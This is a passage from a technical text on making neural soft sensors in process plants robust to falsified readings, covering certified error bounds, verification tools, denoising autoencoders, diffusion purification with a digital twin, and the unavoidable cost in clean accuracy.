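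The sign of a physical effect can differ from the sign of the correlation in plant data. In the sulfur recovery unit's records, for example, high air flow may accompany high tail-gas readings because the controller raises the air flow in response to them. A network constrained to the physical sign would fit these records worse than an unconstrained one, but it might respond more sensibly to a tampered flow reading.

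### A relation steeper than the limit

Some processes respond steeply. When a plant neutralises acidic waste water that contains little buffer, a small change in the flow of alkali near the neutral point moves the pH by several units. Suppose that on scaled variables the true slope there is 8 and the engineer has limited the soft sensor to a slope of 3. Over an interval of 0.1 in the alkali flow, the true pH rises by 0.8 of its range, while the estimate can rise by at most 0.3. The errors at the two ends of the interval therefore differ by at least 0.5, so at one end the error is at least 0.25, which is 1.5 pH units on unaltered data if the pH range runs from 4 to 10. Tan and Wu mention the same risk for their reactor, where too small a cap on the final layer's weights would leave the network unable to match the process.

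In this example, the limit raises the worst-case error under attack for most inputs, as well as the clean error. An accurate sensor with slope 8 has no clean error, and an error of 0.02 in the flow reading shifts its estimate by 0.16. Suppose the limited sensor is correct at the midpoint of the interval. At a distance u from the midpoint, its clean error is 5u, and the same reading error adds 0.06. The total is below 0.16 only when u is less than 0.02, the size of the perturbation. This threshold is the same for any limit below the true slope. Averaged over the whole interval, the worst-case error is 0.185 for the limited sensor and 0.16 for the accurate one.

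An engineer can rescale the inputs to set a limit of 8 for the alkali flow and a tighter limit for the other readings. The estimate then stays as sensitive to errors in the alkali flowmeter as the pH is to the flow itself. Reducing that sensitivity without losing accuracy requires another measurement that carries information about the pH.

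## Proved bounds on a soft sensor's error

A Lipschitz limit is a proved bound on how steeply a soft sensor's output can change, but the same bound must hold for every possible input, including inputs far from where the plant runs. Engineers can get a tighter result by computing a separate bound around each record.

A certified bound is a proved upper limit on the worst-case error, so the earlier inequality gains a third term:

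attack error ≤ worst-case error ≤ certified bound.

The worst-case error is usually harder to compute than the error an attack causes or the certified bound, but it lies between them. If an attack causes an error of 0.09 and the certified bound is 0.10, the worst case is known to within 0.01. If the attack causes 0.03 and the bound is 0.40, the attack is weak, the bound is loose, or both, and these two numbers are not enough to tell which. A high certified bound therefore does not show that a sensor is fragile.

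### Interval propagation by hand

Interval propagation is the simplest way to compute a bound. It starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, the range of every quantity inside the network. A weighted sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the bottom. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

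Take a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x), f(x) = h₁ + h₂.

It computes |2x − 1|. Suppose the reading is 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 0.4.

The true maximum is 0.2, at either end of the range. The bound is twice as high because it allows h₁ and h₂ to be 0.2 together, which would need x to be 0.6 and 0.4 at once. Intervals are computed for each unit separately, so they don't account for how the units depend on each other. The same happens in a network that computes 3h₁ − 2h₂ where both units equal x. The output is x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but the interval bounds are 0 and 1.

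Straight lines preserve some of the connection. When a ReLU's input z runs from l (negative) to u (positive), its output never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the first example that line is 0.5z + 0.1, so

h₁ ≤ 0.5(2x − 1) + 0.1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5(1 − 2x) + 0.1.

Adding the two cancels x and leaves f(x) ≤ 0.2, which is an exact bound. Bounds for larger networks are rarely exact, but such linear relaxations are generally much tighter than interval bounds.

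Another remedy is to split the range at x = 0.5. In each half, one unit is always zero and the other is a straight line, so even plain intervals give the correct 0.2. A ReLU unit loosens the bound only when its input range crosses zero. Exact verification settles whether each such unit is on or off, often with a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. With k undecided units, the solver faces up to 2^k combinations. Solvers rule out most of them early, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the worst-case computation for complete methods grows exponentially with network size.

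### Training on the bound

Suppose a method proves that the estimate stays between ℓ and u for every input in the perturbation set. The squared error is largest at one of the two ends, so it cannot exceed

max((ℓ − y)², (u − y)²).

This is the robust squared error. It equals (|m − y| + w)², where m is the midpoint of the range and w is half its width. For a linear soft sensor, interval bounds are exact, m is the clean estimate, and w is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the formula equals the adversarial training loss. For a network, it is an upper bound on that loss. In the example above, with y = 0, the robust squared error is 0.16 from the interval bound and 0.04 from the exact range.

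ℓ and u depend smoothly enough on the weights for ordinary gradient training to minimise the robust squared error. Training can lower this error by making the network less sensitive, or by tightening the bounds without changing any estimate. For example, replacing 3h₁ − 2h₂ with h₁ keeps the output equal to x but lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.6. Training can also move the points where units switch on or off away from the data. For x between 0.6 and 0.8, neither unit of the |2x − 1| network crosses zero, so interval bounds give the exact output range, 0.2 to 0.6.

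Training with a loose bound may flatten a curve that the data support. To fit a bend in the true relation, a network needs units that switch near it, but the bound overstates the effect of these units and so penalises them too heavily.

Solving a linear program for every record at every training step would be slow. Training can instead use the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Any permitted solution of the dual, not only the best one, gives a valid bound, so a single solution that is quick to compute is enough. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, compared a dual bound with an exact solver on nearly 200 small networks. The dual bound was only slightly too high for most of them, but occasionally far too high.

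Another experiment compared three ways of training classifiers of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, the bound could not rule out a wrong label for 96.6% of test images. A Jacobian penalty, which limits steepness only at the training records, reduced this to 71.7%, and a penalty on the size of the proved output range reduced it to 12.6%. The error on unaltered images was 0.9%, 2.7% and 2.3% respectively. Each figure comes from one training run.

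### A fuel-injection sensor with a proved error

*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applied certified training to a real soft sensor. The sensor estimates how much fuel enters a vehicle engine during a time interval, using a series of readings from one instrument and a single reading from another. It was trained on 20,000 records. A process plant that takes one laboratory sample per shift would need about 18 years to collect that many.

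The network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, small enough for an engine controller. The team set the budgets from the noise they saw in the instruments: 1% for each reading in the series and 0.1% for the single reading, with all inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained four versions:

- Standard training minimised the ordinary squared error.
- Noise augmentation added random noise from the perturbation set to the training inputs.
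- Robust training minimised the robust squared error, using the dual bound.
- Targeted training applied the robust error only to large fuel quantities.

The table gives the mean relative error (MRE), the average of the error divided by the true quantity, on a test set of 1,000 records. The noise column averages 1,000 random draws, the PGD attack took ten steps, and the exact column comes from an MILP solver.

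| Training | Unaltered | Random noise | PGD | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| Noise augmentation | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Targeted | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Random noise raised the standard sensor's error by about 2 percentage points, while the worst case raised it by 39. Training with noise helped a little, but the worst-case error was still 35%.

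Robust training cut the worst-case error by 64% but raised the clean error by 63%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the readings come close to their worst, which the proved bounds don't measure. Training on the dual bound also made it much tighter. The bound exceeded the exact worst case by 4.5 points for the standard sensor but only 0.3 points for the robust one.

Ten steps of PGD found an error within 2 points of the exact worst case for all four sensors, so a plain gradient attack is a good guide to the worst-case error on a network this small. This may not hold for deeper networks or for defences that hide their gradients. The study did not train a sensor on PGD examples, so it cannot show whether training on a bound beats ordinary adversarial training.

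The relative errors are slightly misleading, because dividing by a small quantity makes an error look large. The next table groups the results by the true quantity, as a fraction of the maximum.

| Training | Error | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 15.96% | 8.17% | 4.52% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| | Exact worst case | 125.43% | 48.39% | 28.89% | 19.82% | 15.14% |
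| Robust | Unaltered | 19.79% | 11.45% | 9.50% | 7.32% | 6.76% |
| | Exact worst case | 34.52% | 17.12% | 13.46% | 10.41% | 9.05% |
| Targeted | Unaltered | 14.33% | 7.31% | 5.71% | 3.24% | 2.78% |
| | Exact worst case | 107.48% | 37.16% | 20.91% | 11.97% | 9.03% |

The standard sensor's worst-case absolute error hardly depends on how much fuel the engine receives. Multiplying each worst-case percentage by the middle of its fuel range gives roughly 0.13 to 0.15 of the maximum quantity every time. The 125% figure is large mostly because the error is divided by a small fuel quantity. Robust training also minimises an absolute error, so a plant that cares about relative error would have to weight the loss accordingly.

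### Protecting the range that matters

Large fuel quantities matter more in this application than small ones. Targeted training therefore minimises

0.8 × (squared error on all records) + 0.2 × (robust squared error on records with a true quantity of 0.6 to 1.0).

The first term keeps the small quantities in the training data because the network needs them to generalise well. Within the target range, the targeted sensor had a clean error of about 3%, against 2.7% for standard training, and a worst-case error of 10.69%, against 17.78%. With the two upper ranges weighted in the same proportion, the fully robust sensor had an error of about 7.1% on clean data and 9.8% in the worst case. The targeted sensor's guaranteed worst-case error was therefore about one percentage point higher than the fully robust sensor's, and its clean error was about four points lower.

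Below 0.4, the targeted sensor's worst-case error is closer to the standard sensor's than to the robust one's, and between 0.4 and 0.6 it is about halfway between the two. The guarantee that applies depends on the true quantity, but only the estimate is available in service, so an estimate near the boundary can be misleading. If the true quantity is 0.55 and the sensor has the average worst-case error for the 0.4 to 0.6 range, 21%, the estimate could be as high as 0.67, which looks like a well-protected value. A cautious engineer would therefore extend the target range somewhat below the lowest quantity that matters.

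A refinery could apply the robust term to the debutanizer records near its butane limit, where an error can change a decision, but it would have few of them. If a tenth of a year's 1,100 laboratory samples fell near the limit, the term would use 110 records.

### Network size

In 2018, Wang, Gu and colleagues considered exact methods hard to scale beyond a few hundred ReLU units. Verification tools have since improved considerably. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest in which each tool must prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. One task uses three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor time series, a regression task much like a soft sensor's. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, ten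 to forty times as many as the silicon-crystal sensor. Seven tools solved all 62 queries, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. However, the robustness queries let only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs vary, which makes them easier to verify than if every input could vary.

In a second regression task, networks with up to 680,000 parameters predict settings for an electricity grid. Results depended heavily on the tool. The best one solved 68 of 69 queries and the fifth-best solved 19.

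Verification can still be slow after certified training. On six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, the winning tool could not resolve 2,994 of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds per query. Such classifiers have thousands of inputs and far more units than a typical soft sensor, so a soft sensor's size is unlikely to be the main obstacle to verifying it.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. A plant that relies on a certificate should check it with a second tool. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

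### Recurrent networks and preprocessing

Many soft sensors use recurrent networks to process readings in time order, and recurrent networks remain much harder to verify. None of the architectures in the competition's overview of benchmarks is recurrent. A recurrent network feeds its output back into itself, so looseness in the bounds at one step carries into the next. For example, the |2x − 1| network had a true output range of 0 to 0.2 and an interval range of 0 to 0.4. Feeding each range through the same network again gives 0.6 to 1.0 for the true range and 0.2 to 1.0 for the interval. The excess width doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, even though no unit crosses zero in the second pass.

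Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, tighten proved bounds by splitting the ranges of the few units that matter most. They tested classifiers on 50 samples at a time, widening the perturbation until a linear relaxation could no longer prove robustness, then trying to recover the proof by splitting. With 128 ReLU units, splitting recovered 25 of 50 proofs for sequences of 8 steps and 4 of 50 for sequences of 32 steps. A soft sensor that reads a window of 30 records would be close to the 32-step case.

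Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common type of recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, are even harder to verify. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the gates, which multiply two varying quantities. Lin and Hong's LSTMs had at most 32 units and 7 steps, and at 7 steps splitting recovered between 8 and 15 proofs out of 50. These tests all check whether a label stays the same, but a soft sensor needs a numerical range for its output. The same relaxations can provide one, though a correct range is of little use if it is too wide. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) seeks a numerical limit on the sensitivity of recurrent networks.

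Preprocessing can also complicate verification. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) recommends writing the preprocessing as an extra layer at the front of the network, so that a tool that supports the operations involved can verify the whole pipeline. For a soft sensor that uses window means, minima and maxima, the perturbation budget would then apply to the raw readings, as it should.

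Some verification work has been done on process equipment, but on controllers rather than soft sensors. *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (2023) examines a neural network meant to run on an industrial controller and control a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's slides on the project, *BE ICS activities*, list the methods compared, including two general verification tools, a checker for industrial controller programs, and ordinary testing. The network was not yet in service at the time.

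### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds only inside its perturbation set. The fuel sensor's 16.51% bound does not cover an instrument that drifts by 2% or an intruder who can send any value. Engineers can recompute the bound for larger perturbations, but it may then be too wide to be useful.

The 16.51% is also an average over 1,000 test records. Some records have larger worst-case errors, and new records may differ from the tested ones. The bound on the shift can still be used in live operation, because computing it does not require the true value. If the received readings are within the budget of the correct ones, the range of estimates for all readings within the budget of those received must contain the estimate that the correct readings would have given. Exact verification of the fuel sensor took 15 to 20 minutes for the test set, about a second per record. That is too slow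 for an engine, but a plant that produces an estimate every 15 minutes could show operators this range with each one.

The certified range covers the effect of input errors within the budget, but not the model's own error. If the range is 0.27 to 0.33, those input errors cannot have moved the estimate outside it, but the true butane content could still be 0.40 if the model is wrong. Catalyst ageing or a new operating point can make the model wrong without violating any condition of the certificate.

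Bias updating adds the same amount to ℓ and u, so the width of the certified range doesn't change and needs no new proof. Retraining changes the weights, so the engineer has to verify the network again.

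## Denoising the inputs before prediction

An engineer can clean the readings before they reach the soft sensor f. A denoiser g corrects the received readings x′, and the estimate becomes f(g(x′)). This suits a plant that bought its soft sensor from a supplier or spent months validating it, because f doesn't change.

Denoisers work much better on random noise than on deliberately chosen perturbations. Random errors are independent between instruments and usually between records, so most of them conflict with the other readings or with neighboring records, and averaging shrinks them. An attacker can choose errors that are consistent across instruments and persist over time. The worst-case error of a defended soft sensor depends on the predictor f and the denoiser g together, because inputs that cause large errors in f alone may become harmless after denoising, while others pass through g unchanged.

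### Projection onto the usual correlations

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest denoiser in process engineering. It finds the directions in which past readings varied most, keeps the part of a new record that lies along the first few, and discards the rest. *Industrial Control under Non-Ideal Measurements* describes this as splitting the measurements into a signal space and a noise space. Soft sensors built on principal components regression or partial least squares already include such a step, because their estimates depend only on a few combinations of the readings.

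The debutanizer's two bottom thermometers always agree in past data, so their readings vary only along the direction in which both move equally. Projecting onto that direction replaces each reading with the mean of the two. A false increase of 0.04 on one thermometer therefore becomes 0.02 on both, and the soft sensor receives the same input as it would if both thermometers had a false increase of 0.02.

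Whether halving the error helps depends on the model that receives the projected readings. With the weights of 3 and −2 from the earlier example, an error of +0.04 in the first thermometer's reading shifts the estimate by 0.12 without projection and by 0.02 with it. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the shift is 0.02 either way, because that model already averages the two readings.

Any denoiser that learns from plant data likewise removes deviations that break the usual correlations and keeps those that fit them. Random noise in seven readings spreads evenly over seven directions, so keeping only two of them cuts the noise's typical length to √(2/7), or 53%, of its original value. An attacker, however, can put the whole perturbation into the two directions that remain. In the extreme case, the attacker replays readings from a real record with a different butane content, so every reading is false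 but the usual correlations still hold.

Projection can increase the worst-case error. Suppose one reading always moves twice as far as another, and the soft sensor uses only the first, with a weight of 1. Errors of up to ε in each reading then shift its estimate by at most ε. Projecting the readings onto the direction in which they normally move together changes the effective weights to 0.8 and 0.4. Clean estimates stay the same, since 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2, but the largest shift becomes 1.2ε if an intruder controls both readings. It falls to 0.8ε if only one instrument is faulty.

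### Denoising autoencoders

PCA works best when the relations between readings are linear. A denoising autoencoder is its usual extension to curved ones. *Autoencoder-Based Dempster-Shafer Decision-Making Framework for Intelligent Process Monitoring*, which uses one for chemical processes, sets out the training:

1. Take a clean record x and corrupt it to get x̃, for example by adding noise.
2. Encode it as h = s(W_E x̃ + b_E), where s is an activation function and h is a list of hidden features.
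3. Decode the features into a reconstruction x̂ = s(W_D h + b_D).
4. Adjust both sets of weights to lower ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance to the clean record.

The network must recover x from x̃, so it cannot succeed by copying its input. Once trained, it processes the inputs before they reach the soft sensor.

The more noise is added in training, the less weight the denoiser gives each reading. If a temperature has a standard deviation of 3% of its range and the training noise has 2%, the best linear denoiser passes on only 69% of any change in that reading, including real changes. This is the same loss of response that the plain gradient penalty caused. Redundant instruments reduce the loss. A second thermometer measuring the same temperature raises the figure to 82%, because the mean of the two readings is less noisy.

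*Adaptive denoising autoencoder for robust fault detection* points out that artificial noise is often very different from the noise in real plants. It trains a chain of autoencoders with noise from a diffusion model fitted to the process, and tests them on the Tennessee Eastman process. *Contrastive blind denoising autoencoder for real time denoising* (2023) needs no prior knowledge of the noise. Both methods target naturally occurring disturbances, and matching everyday noise well is little evidence that they can handle deliberately chosen errors.

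*Adversarial training-based denoising autoencoder for robustness against industrial data noise* proposes Adv-DAE for plants that cannot collect examples of every kind of noise. The method needs only noise-free records for training. At each training step, a gradient-based attack finds the corruption that does the most damage to a clean record, and the network learns to undo it. The paper reports that Adv-DAE extracted features more robustly than the methods it was compared with on benchmark images, the Tennessee Eastman process and data from a real aluminium electrolysis plant. It also analyses the convergence of the training.

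This evidence concerns noise interference, the study's stated purpose. For a soft sensor, the choice of error that the training attack maximises matters a lot, because an autoencoder's loss weights all readings equally and a soft sensor does not. In the invented debutanizer model, an error left in the top temperature shifts the butane estimate six times as far as the same error in a bottom temperature. An engineer could instead train the denoiser to minimise (f(g(x′)) − f(x))², which counts only the errors that change the estimate and needs no laboratory values.

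### A denoiser in front of a regression model

Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, tested denoising autoencoders on forecasts of a wind turbine's power output. The forecaster is a recurrent network that takes recent wind speed, wind direction, temperature and power as inputs. The data cover 245 days at ten-minute intervals, with roughly the last fifth kept for testing.

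Their attack is a momentum version of FGSM with 60 steps. They first trained an ordinary denoising autoencoder on a mix of unaltered records and records attacked at a single strength, 0.12. Their own version, MLI-DAE, trains on attack strengths that rise from 0.01 to 0.21 over five or eight rounds. The table gives the forecaster's mean absolute percentage error at a strength of 0.21. The error is 12.92% without an attack or a denoiser.

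| Denoiser | Increase without attack | Attack computed on the forecaster | Attack computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.05% | 33.82% |
| Ordinary, one strength | 1.11% | 29.11% | 32.15% |
| MLI-DAE, five rounds | 0.40% | 18.68% | 24.42% |
| MLI-DAE, eight rounds | 0.63% | 22.34% | 27.79% |

Denoising adds little error on clean data, and five-round MLI-DAE removes 84% of the extra error that the direct attack causes. The transfer attack (last column) causes less error than the direct attack on the undefended forecaster, but more when any of the denoisers is used. Five-round MLI-DAE removes 45% of the extra error from the transfer attack, and the ordinary denoiser removes 8%. Min and colleagues explain that the training set did not include the substitute model's adversarial examples. The denoisers seem to have learned, at least partly, to recognise the pattern of one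 attack.

Neither attack took the denoiser into account. Min and colleagues call the direct attack white-box, but its gradients come from the forecaster alone. Including the denoiser would have been easy because its activation function is linear. The whole autoencoder is therefore a single matrix and an offset, and an attack through it needs one extra matrix multiplication per step. How much of the 84% would remain under such an attack is unknown. The attack strength of 0.21 is also far above the budgets of 0.02 to 0.05 used for soft sensors. At 0.01, the same attack raised the undefended error only from 12.92% to 15.93%.

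### Rounding the readings

Quantization, the rounding that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* proposes combining with adversarial training, is a much cruder denoiser.

Rounding inputs to levels 0.05 apart removes some perturbations and enlarges others. If an attacker adds 0.01 to a reading of 0.51, the result still rounds to 0.50, so the perturbation has no effect. Adding 0.01 to a reading of 0.52 changes the rounded value from 0.50 to 0.55, which is a change of 0.05. For readings spread evenly between levels, a change of 0.01 crosses a rounding boundary one time in five and becomes five times as large when it does, so the average effect is the same as without rounding.

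For the invented linear model, quantization therefore doesn't reduce the average worst-case shift. At a budget of 0.01 it stays at 0.01 × 2.2 = 0.022, measured from the rounded estimate. The shift does vary more between records. Some become immune, and others, with several readings near a boundary, become much more exposed. With seven readings, the chance that at least one is within reach of a useful boundary is 79%. Rounding can help a classifier because small changes in its score usually leave the label unchanged, but a soft sensor has no such margin.

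Rounding also adds error to clean data, up to 0.025 per reading here, and hides real changes smaller than a step. The rounded value is constant between boundaries, so its gradient there is zero. This can weaken gradient-based attacks and make the defence look better than it is.

### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise. Training takes a clean record z₀, mixes it with random noise ε,

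z_t = √ā × z₀ + √(1 − ā) × ε,

and fits a network to predict ε from z_t. The factor ā falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. To purify an input, the defender adds noise up to some intermediate level and then lets the network take it away again, in one step or many. The added noise swamps a small perturbation, and the network fills in what clean data usually look like.

When the data are normally distributed, purification acts as a soft version of projection. Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 1 and ā = 0.88, so that the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Along a direction in which the data have variance v, purification on average keeps the fraction 0.88v/(0.88v + 0.12) of the input. If two thermometers have a correlation of 0.99, it keeps 94% of an error common to both and 7% of a disagreement between them. More noise removes more of the perturbation,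 but also more of the real signal. On images, *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purification was most robust with a moderate diffusion length.

The number of denoising steps matters for a plant that needs quick predictions. *ADBM* (2024) tested how it affects accuracy on small photographs. With a random sampler, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.5% at 100 steps to 17.6% at one step. With a deterministic sampler, it fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%, and accuracy under attack stayed at about 41%. One step can therefore be enough with a deterministic sampler, although 41% accuracy under attack is modest.

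Purification usually involves random noise, so an attacker can average the gradient over many draws of that noise. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) shows the effect on a diffusion-based detector of defects in product photographs. The detector's area under the ROC curve (100 is perfect separation of good and defective items) averaged 99.6 on unaltered images from four product categories. A standard set of strong attacks lowered it to 80.1, and a version of those attacks that averages over the noise lowered it to 75.6.

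### The digital-twin purifier for hot forming

A purifier trained on plant data can output readings that are typical of the data but physically impossible. To prevent this, *A Physics-Aware Latent Diffusion Framework for Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations* (Nikolakis and Catti, 2026) adds a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the real process and tracks its state. The twin describes a line that heats steel bars in an induction furnace, removes the scale with pressurised water and passes the bars on for forming. It has four state variables, including the bar's temperature and the electrical power, and updates ten times a second.

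Each bar comes with a six-second window of nine signals at 100 samples a second. The purifier processes it as follows:

1. An autoencoder's encoder turns the window into hidden features.
2. The diffusion network predicts the noise in the features and removes it in one step.
3. The decoder turns the features back into signals.
4. The twin checks these signals against upper and lower limits, limits on the rate of change, the energy used over the window, and its own expected values. Each violation adds to a penalty L.
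5. The features move a small step down the gradient of L, and the decoder produces the final signals.

For example, the steel's surface temperature after heating must lie between 1,050 and 1,300 °C and may change by at most 1 °C between samples. The purified signals then go to an existing recurrent network that classifies each bar as good or defective. Because the purifier protects a quality classifier, its results carry over only partly to a soft sensor.

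The data set has over 40,000 bars from four weeks of production, and the test set is a fifth of them, taken from separate batches. Nikolakis and Catti altered the test signals with FGSM and 20-step PGD at budgets of 1%, 2% and 3% of each signal's physical range. They also injected ordinary disturbances such as calibration shifts, gaps and spikes of up to half the range.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Good bars rejected under attack | Delay (95th percentile) |
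|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 61.0% | 9.6% | 32 ms |
| Low-pass filter and clipping | 92.9% | 68.4% | 7.1% | 36 ms |
| Diffusion without the twin | 92.1% | 73.2% | 6.0% | 148 ms |
| Diffusion with the twin | 92.8% | 81.5% | 4.2% | 193 ms |

Adding the twin to plain diffusion gains 8.3 points and recovers half of the clean accuracy that plain diffusion loses. Filtering and clipping take 4 ms and account for 7.4 points of the total 20.5-point gain. Part of every gain may come from removing the injected spikes and gaps, which is easier than removing an attack.

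The accuracies are hard to interpret. About 91% of the bars are good, so a rule that accepted every bar would be 91% accurate under any attack but would never find a defect. The figures also conflict if accuracy means the share of bars classified correctly. With 9% of bars defective and 4.2% of good bars rejected, at most 13% of the classifications could be wrong, but an accuracy of 81.5% implies 18.5%. The figures agree if accuracy was averaged over the two classes. The classifier would then have caught about 67% of the defective bars under attack, compared with about 32% without a defence, a considerable improvement.

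### Whether the attack went through the purifier

The 81.5% comes from attacks computed with full knowledge of the classifier and none of the purifier. Nikolakis and Catti also ran a lighter test at the 3% budget in which the attack accounts for the purifier, and robust accuracy fell by about a further 4.5%.

That test used a shortcut called BPDA, which sends the attack's input through the real purifier but computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists this shortcut as ineffective against diffusion-based purifiers, so the 4.5% is more likely to understate the loss than to overstate it. The shortcut suits defences that have no usable gradients, such as image compression. Diffusion purifiers have usable gradients, but computing them through many denoising steps often takes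 an impractical amount of memory, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains. The hot-forming purifier takes a single step, so computing its exact gradient should have been practical.

Keeping the purifier secret may not do much to stop attacks. Wang and colleagues computed attacks on one image purifier and applied them to others, including filters, compression and diffusion models. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

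A careful attacker can also evade the twin's checks. An ordinary attack alters each sample separately, and at 3% of the range it can push neighbouring temperature samples up to 15 °C apart. The limit is 1 °C, so the purifier can suppress such jumps. However, a constant false offset of 7.5 °C is also within the 3% budget and stays within the rate-of-change limit. Similarly, a constant 9 kW added to the power signal adds 54 kJ over the window, which is within the energy check's 100 kJ tolerance.

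Three of the nine signals (line speed, water pressure and descaling flow) are also inputs to the twin, so an intruder who alters them at the source could shift the twin as well. Nikolakis and Catti tested how errors in the twin affect the result, but not errors chosen by an attacker. Delaying the twin's state by half a second lowered accuracy under attack from 81.5% to 79.1%, and a 20 °C error in both of its temperatures lowered it to 77.1%.

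### Delay, computing load and unusual process states

Filtering over time is the simplest way to remove random noise from a single instrument, but it delays the soft sensor's response. Averaging the last five records reduces independent noise to 45% of its original size but lags a steadily rising reading by two records. On the debutanizer, which is sampled every 15 minutes, that lag is 30 minutes, as long as the shortest chromatograph delay that the soft sensor is meant to avoid. On a line sampled 100 times a second, it is only 20 milliseconds. The filter also passes an attacker's constant offset in full after five records. Projection uses only the current record, so it adds no delay and is the better choice where sampling is slow and instruments overlap.

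Computing load is seldom a problem for a soft sensor. The twin-guided purifier took 193 ms per bar on a graphics processor, on a line that produces a bar every 45 seconds. With 27 signals instead of nine, it took 339 ms. It was slower without a graphics processor, especially when several requests arrived at once. The engineers tried ten denoising steps but settled on one because the plant needed real-time operation. A soft sensor that gives an estimate every 15 minutes would have time for all ten, although Nikolakis and Catti found that extra steps gave diminishing returns.

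A more serious problem is that denoising can remove real but unusual states. Suppose the debutanizer's feed changes, and the sixth-tray temperature rises while the top temperature stays the same. If the past data contain no such record, a denoiser treats the rise as an error and pulls the reading back towards its usual value. The soft sensor then reports a normal butane content while the actual content is changing. This barely increases the average error on clean data, because such records are rare in the test data as well.

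The hot-forming purifier has the same weakness, and it can be quantified. Nikolakis and Catti set each limit on the rate of change at the 99th percentile of normal operation, so 1% of normal steps exceed it. With 600 samples of nine signals, that is about 54 violations in an ordinary window. The mild penalty discourages these steps without erasing them, but a stronger one would distort sharp but valid transitions. The team chose the penalty strength on validation data as a compromise.

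A plant can limit the damage by logging how much the denoiser changes each record. A large change means either the readings are false or the process is in a state the denoiser has not learned, and in both cases an operator should check before relying on the estimate. The hot-forming system already stores the size of the constraint violations with each decision and sends bars with low classifier confidence to manual review.

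## The cost in accuracy on clean plant data

Denoisers pull unusual but real readings towards normal, and smoothness limits and adversarial training weaken the estimate's response to real changes in the plant. All three methods can raise the error on clean data. Better training avoids part of the increase, but the rest is unavoidable because some plant states have readings so similar that errors of size ε can make them look the same.

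### Two states with the same readings

The argument for an unavoidable error goes as follows:

1. A plant has two real states, a and b. No reading differs between them by more than 2ε, but the true values of the primary variable, y_a and y_b, are different.
2. The readings halfway between the two states lie within ε of both. An attacker, or an unlucky set of instrument errors, can therefore produce exactly these halfway readings in either state.
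3. A soft sensor gives one estimate, v, for one set of readings.
4. The error is |v − y_a| if the plant is in state a and |v − y_b| if it is in state b. These two errors add up to at least |y_a − y_b|, so the larger one is at least half the gap.

This holds for every model, regardless of network size or how many records the plant collects. Only the premise in step 1 can fail, for example if the plant installs an extra instrument that reads differently in the two states. For a model that uses a window of past records, the result applies only if the readings in the two states stay within 2ε of each other over the whole window.

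The argument limits the worst-case error but does not by itself imply any clean error. If the states are exactly 2ε apart, a model can be right at both of them and give the average of y_a and y_b halfway between. The clean cost appears when the states are within ε of each other. An attacker can then present the readings of b while the plant is in a. The estimate for those readings should be y_b on clean data and y_a under attack, so

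clean error in b + worst-case error in a ≥ |y_a − y_b|.

If a model has no clean error in b, its worst-case error in a is at least the gap. Reducing that worst-case error to half the gap requires a clean error in b of at least half the gap.

*Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an attacker who corrupts training data. The attacker alters some of the training values so that two different relations produce identical data, and the error is then at least half the largest difference between the relations. In a plant, the altered values would be falsified laboratory results. Defences against altered readings do not address that threat, because they use the falsified results as training targets.

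### A small temperature difference

Suppose the primary variable is 10(t₁ − t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are scaled temperatures that never differ by more than 0.03, so its true value stays between −0.3 and 0.3. Heat balances have this form because the heat a stream picks up in an exchanger is proportional to the difference between its outlet and inlet temperatures.

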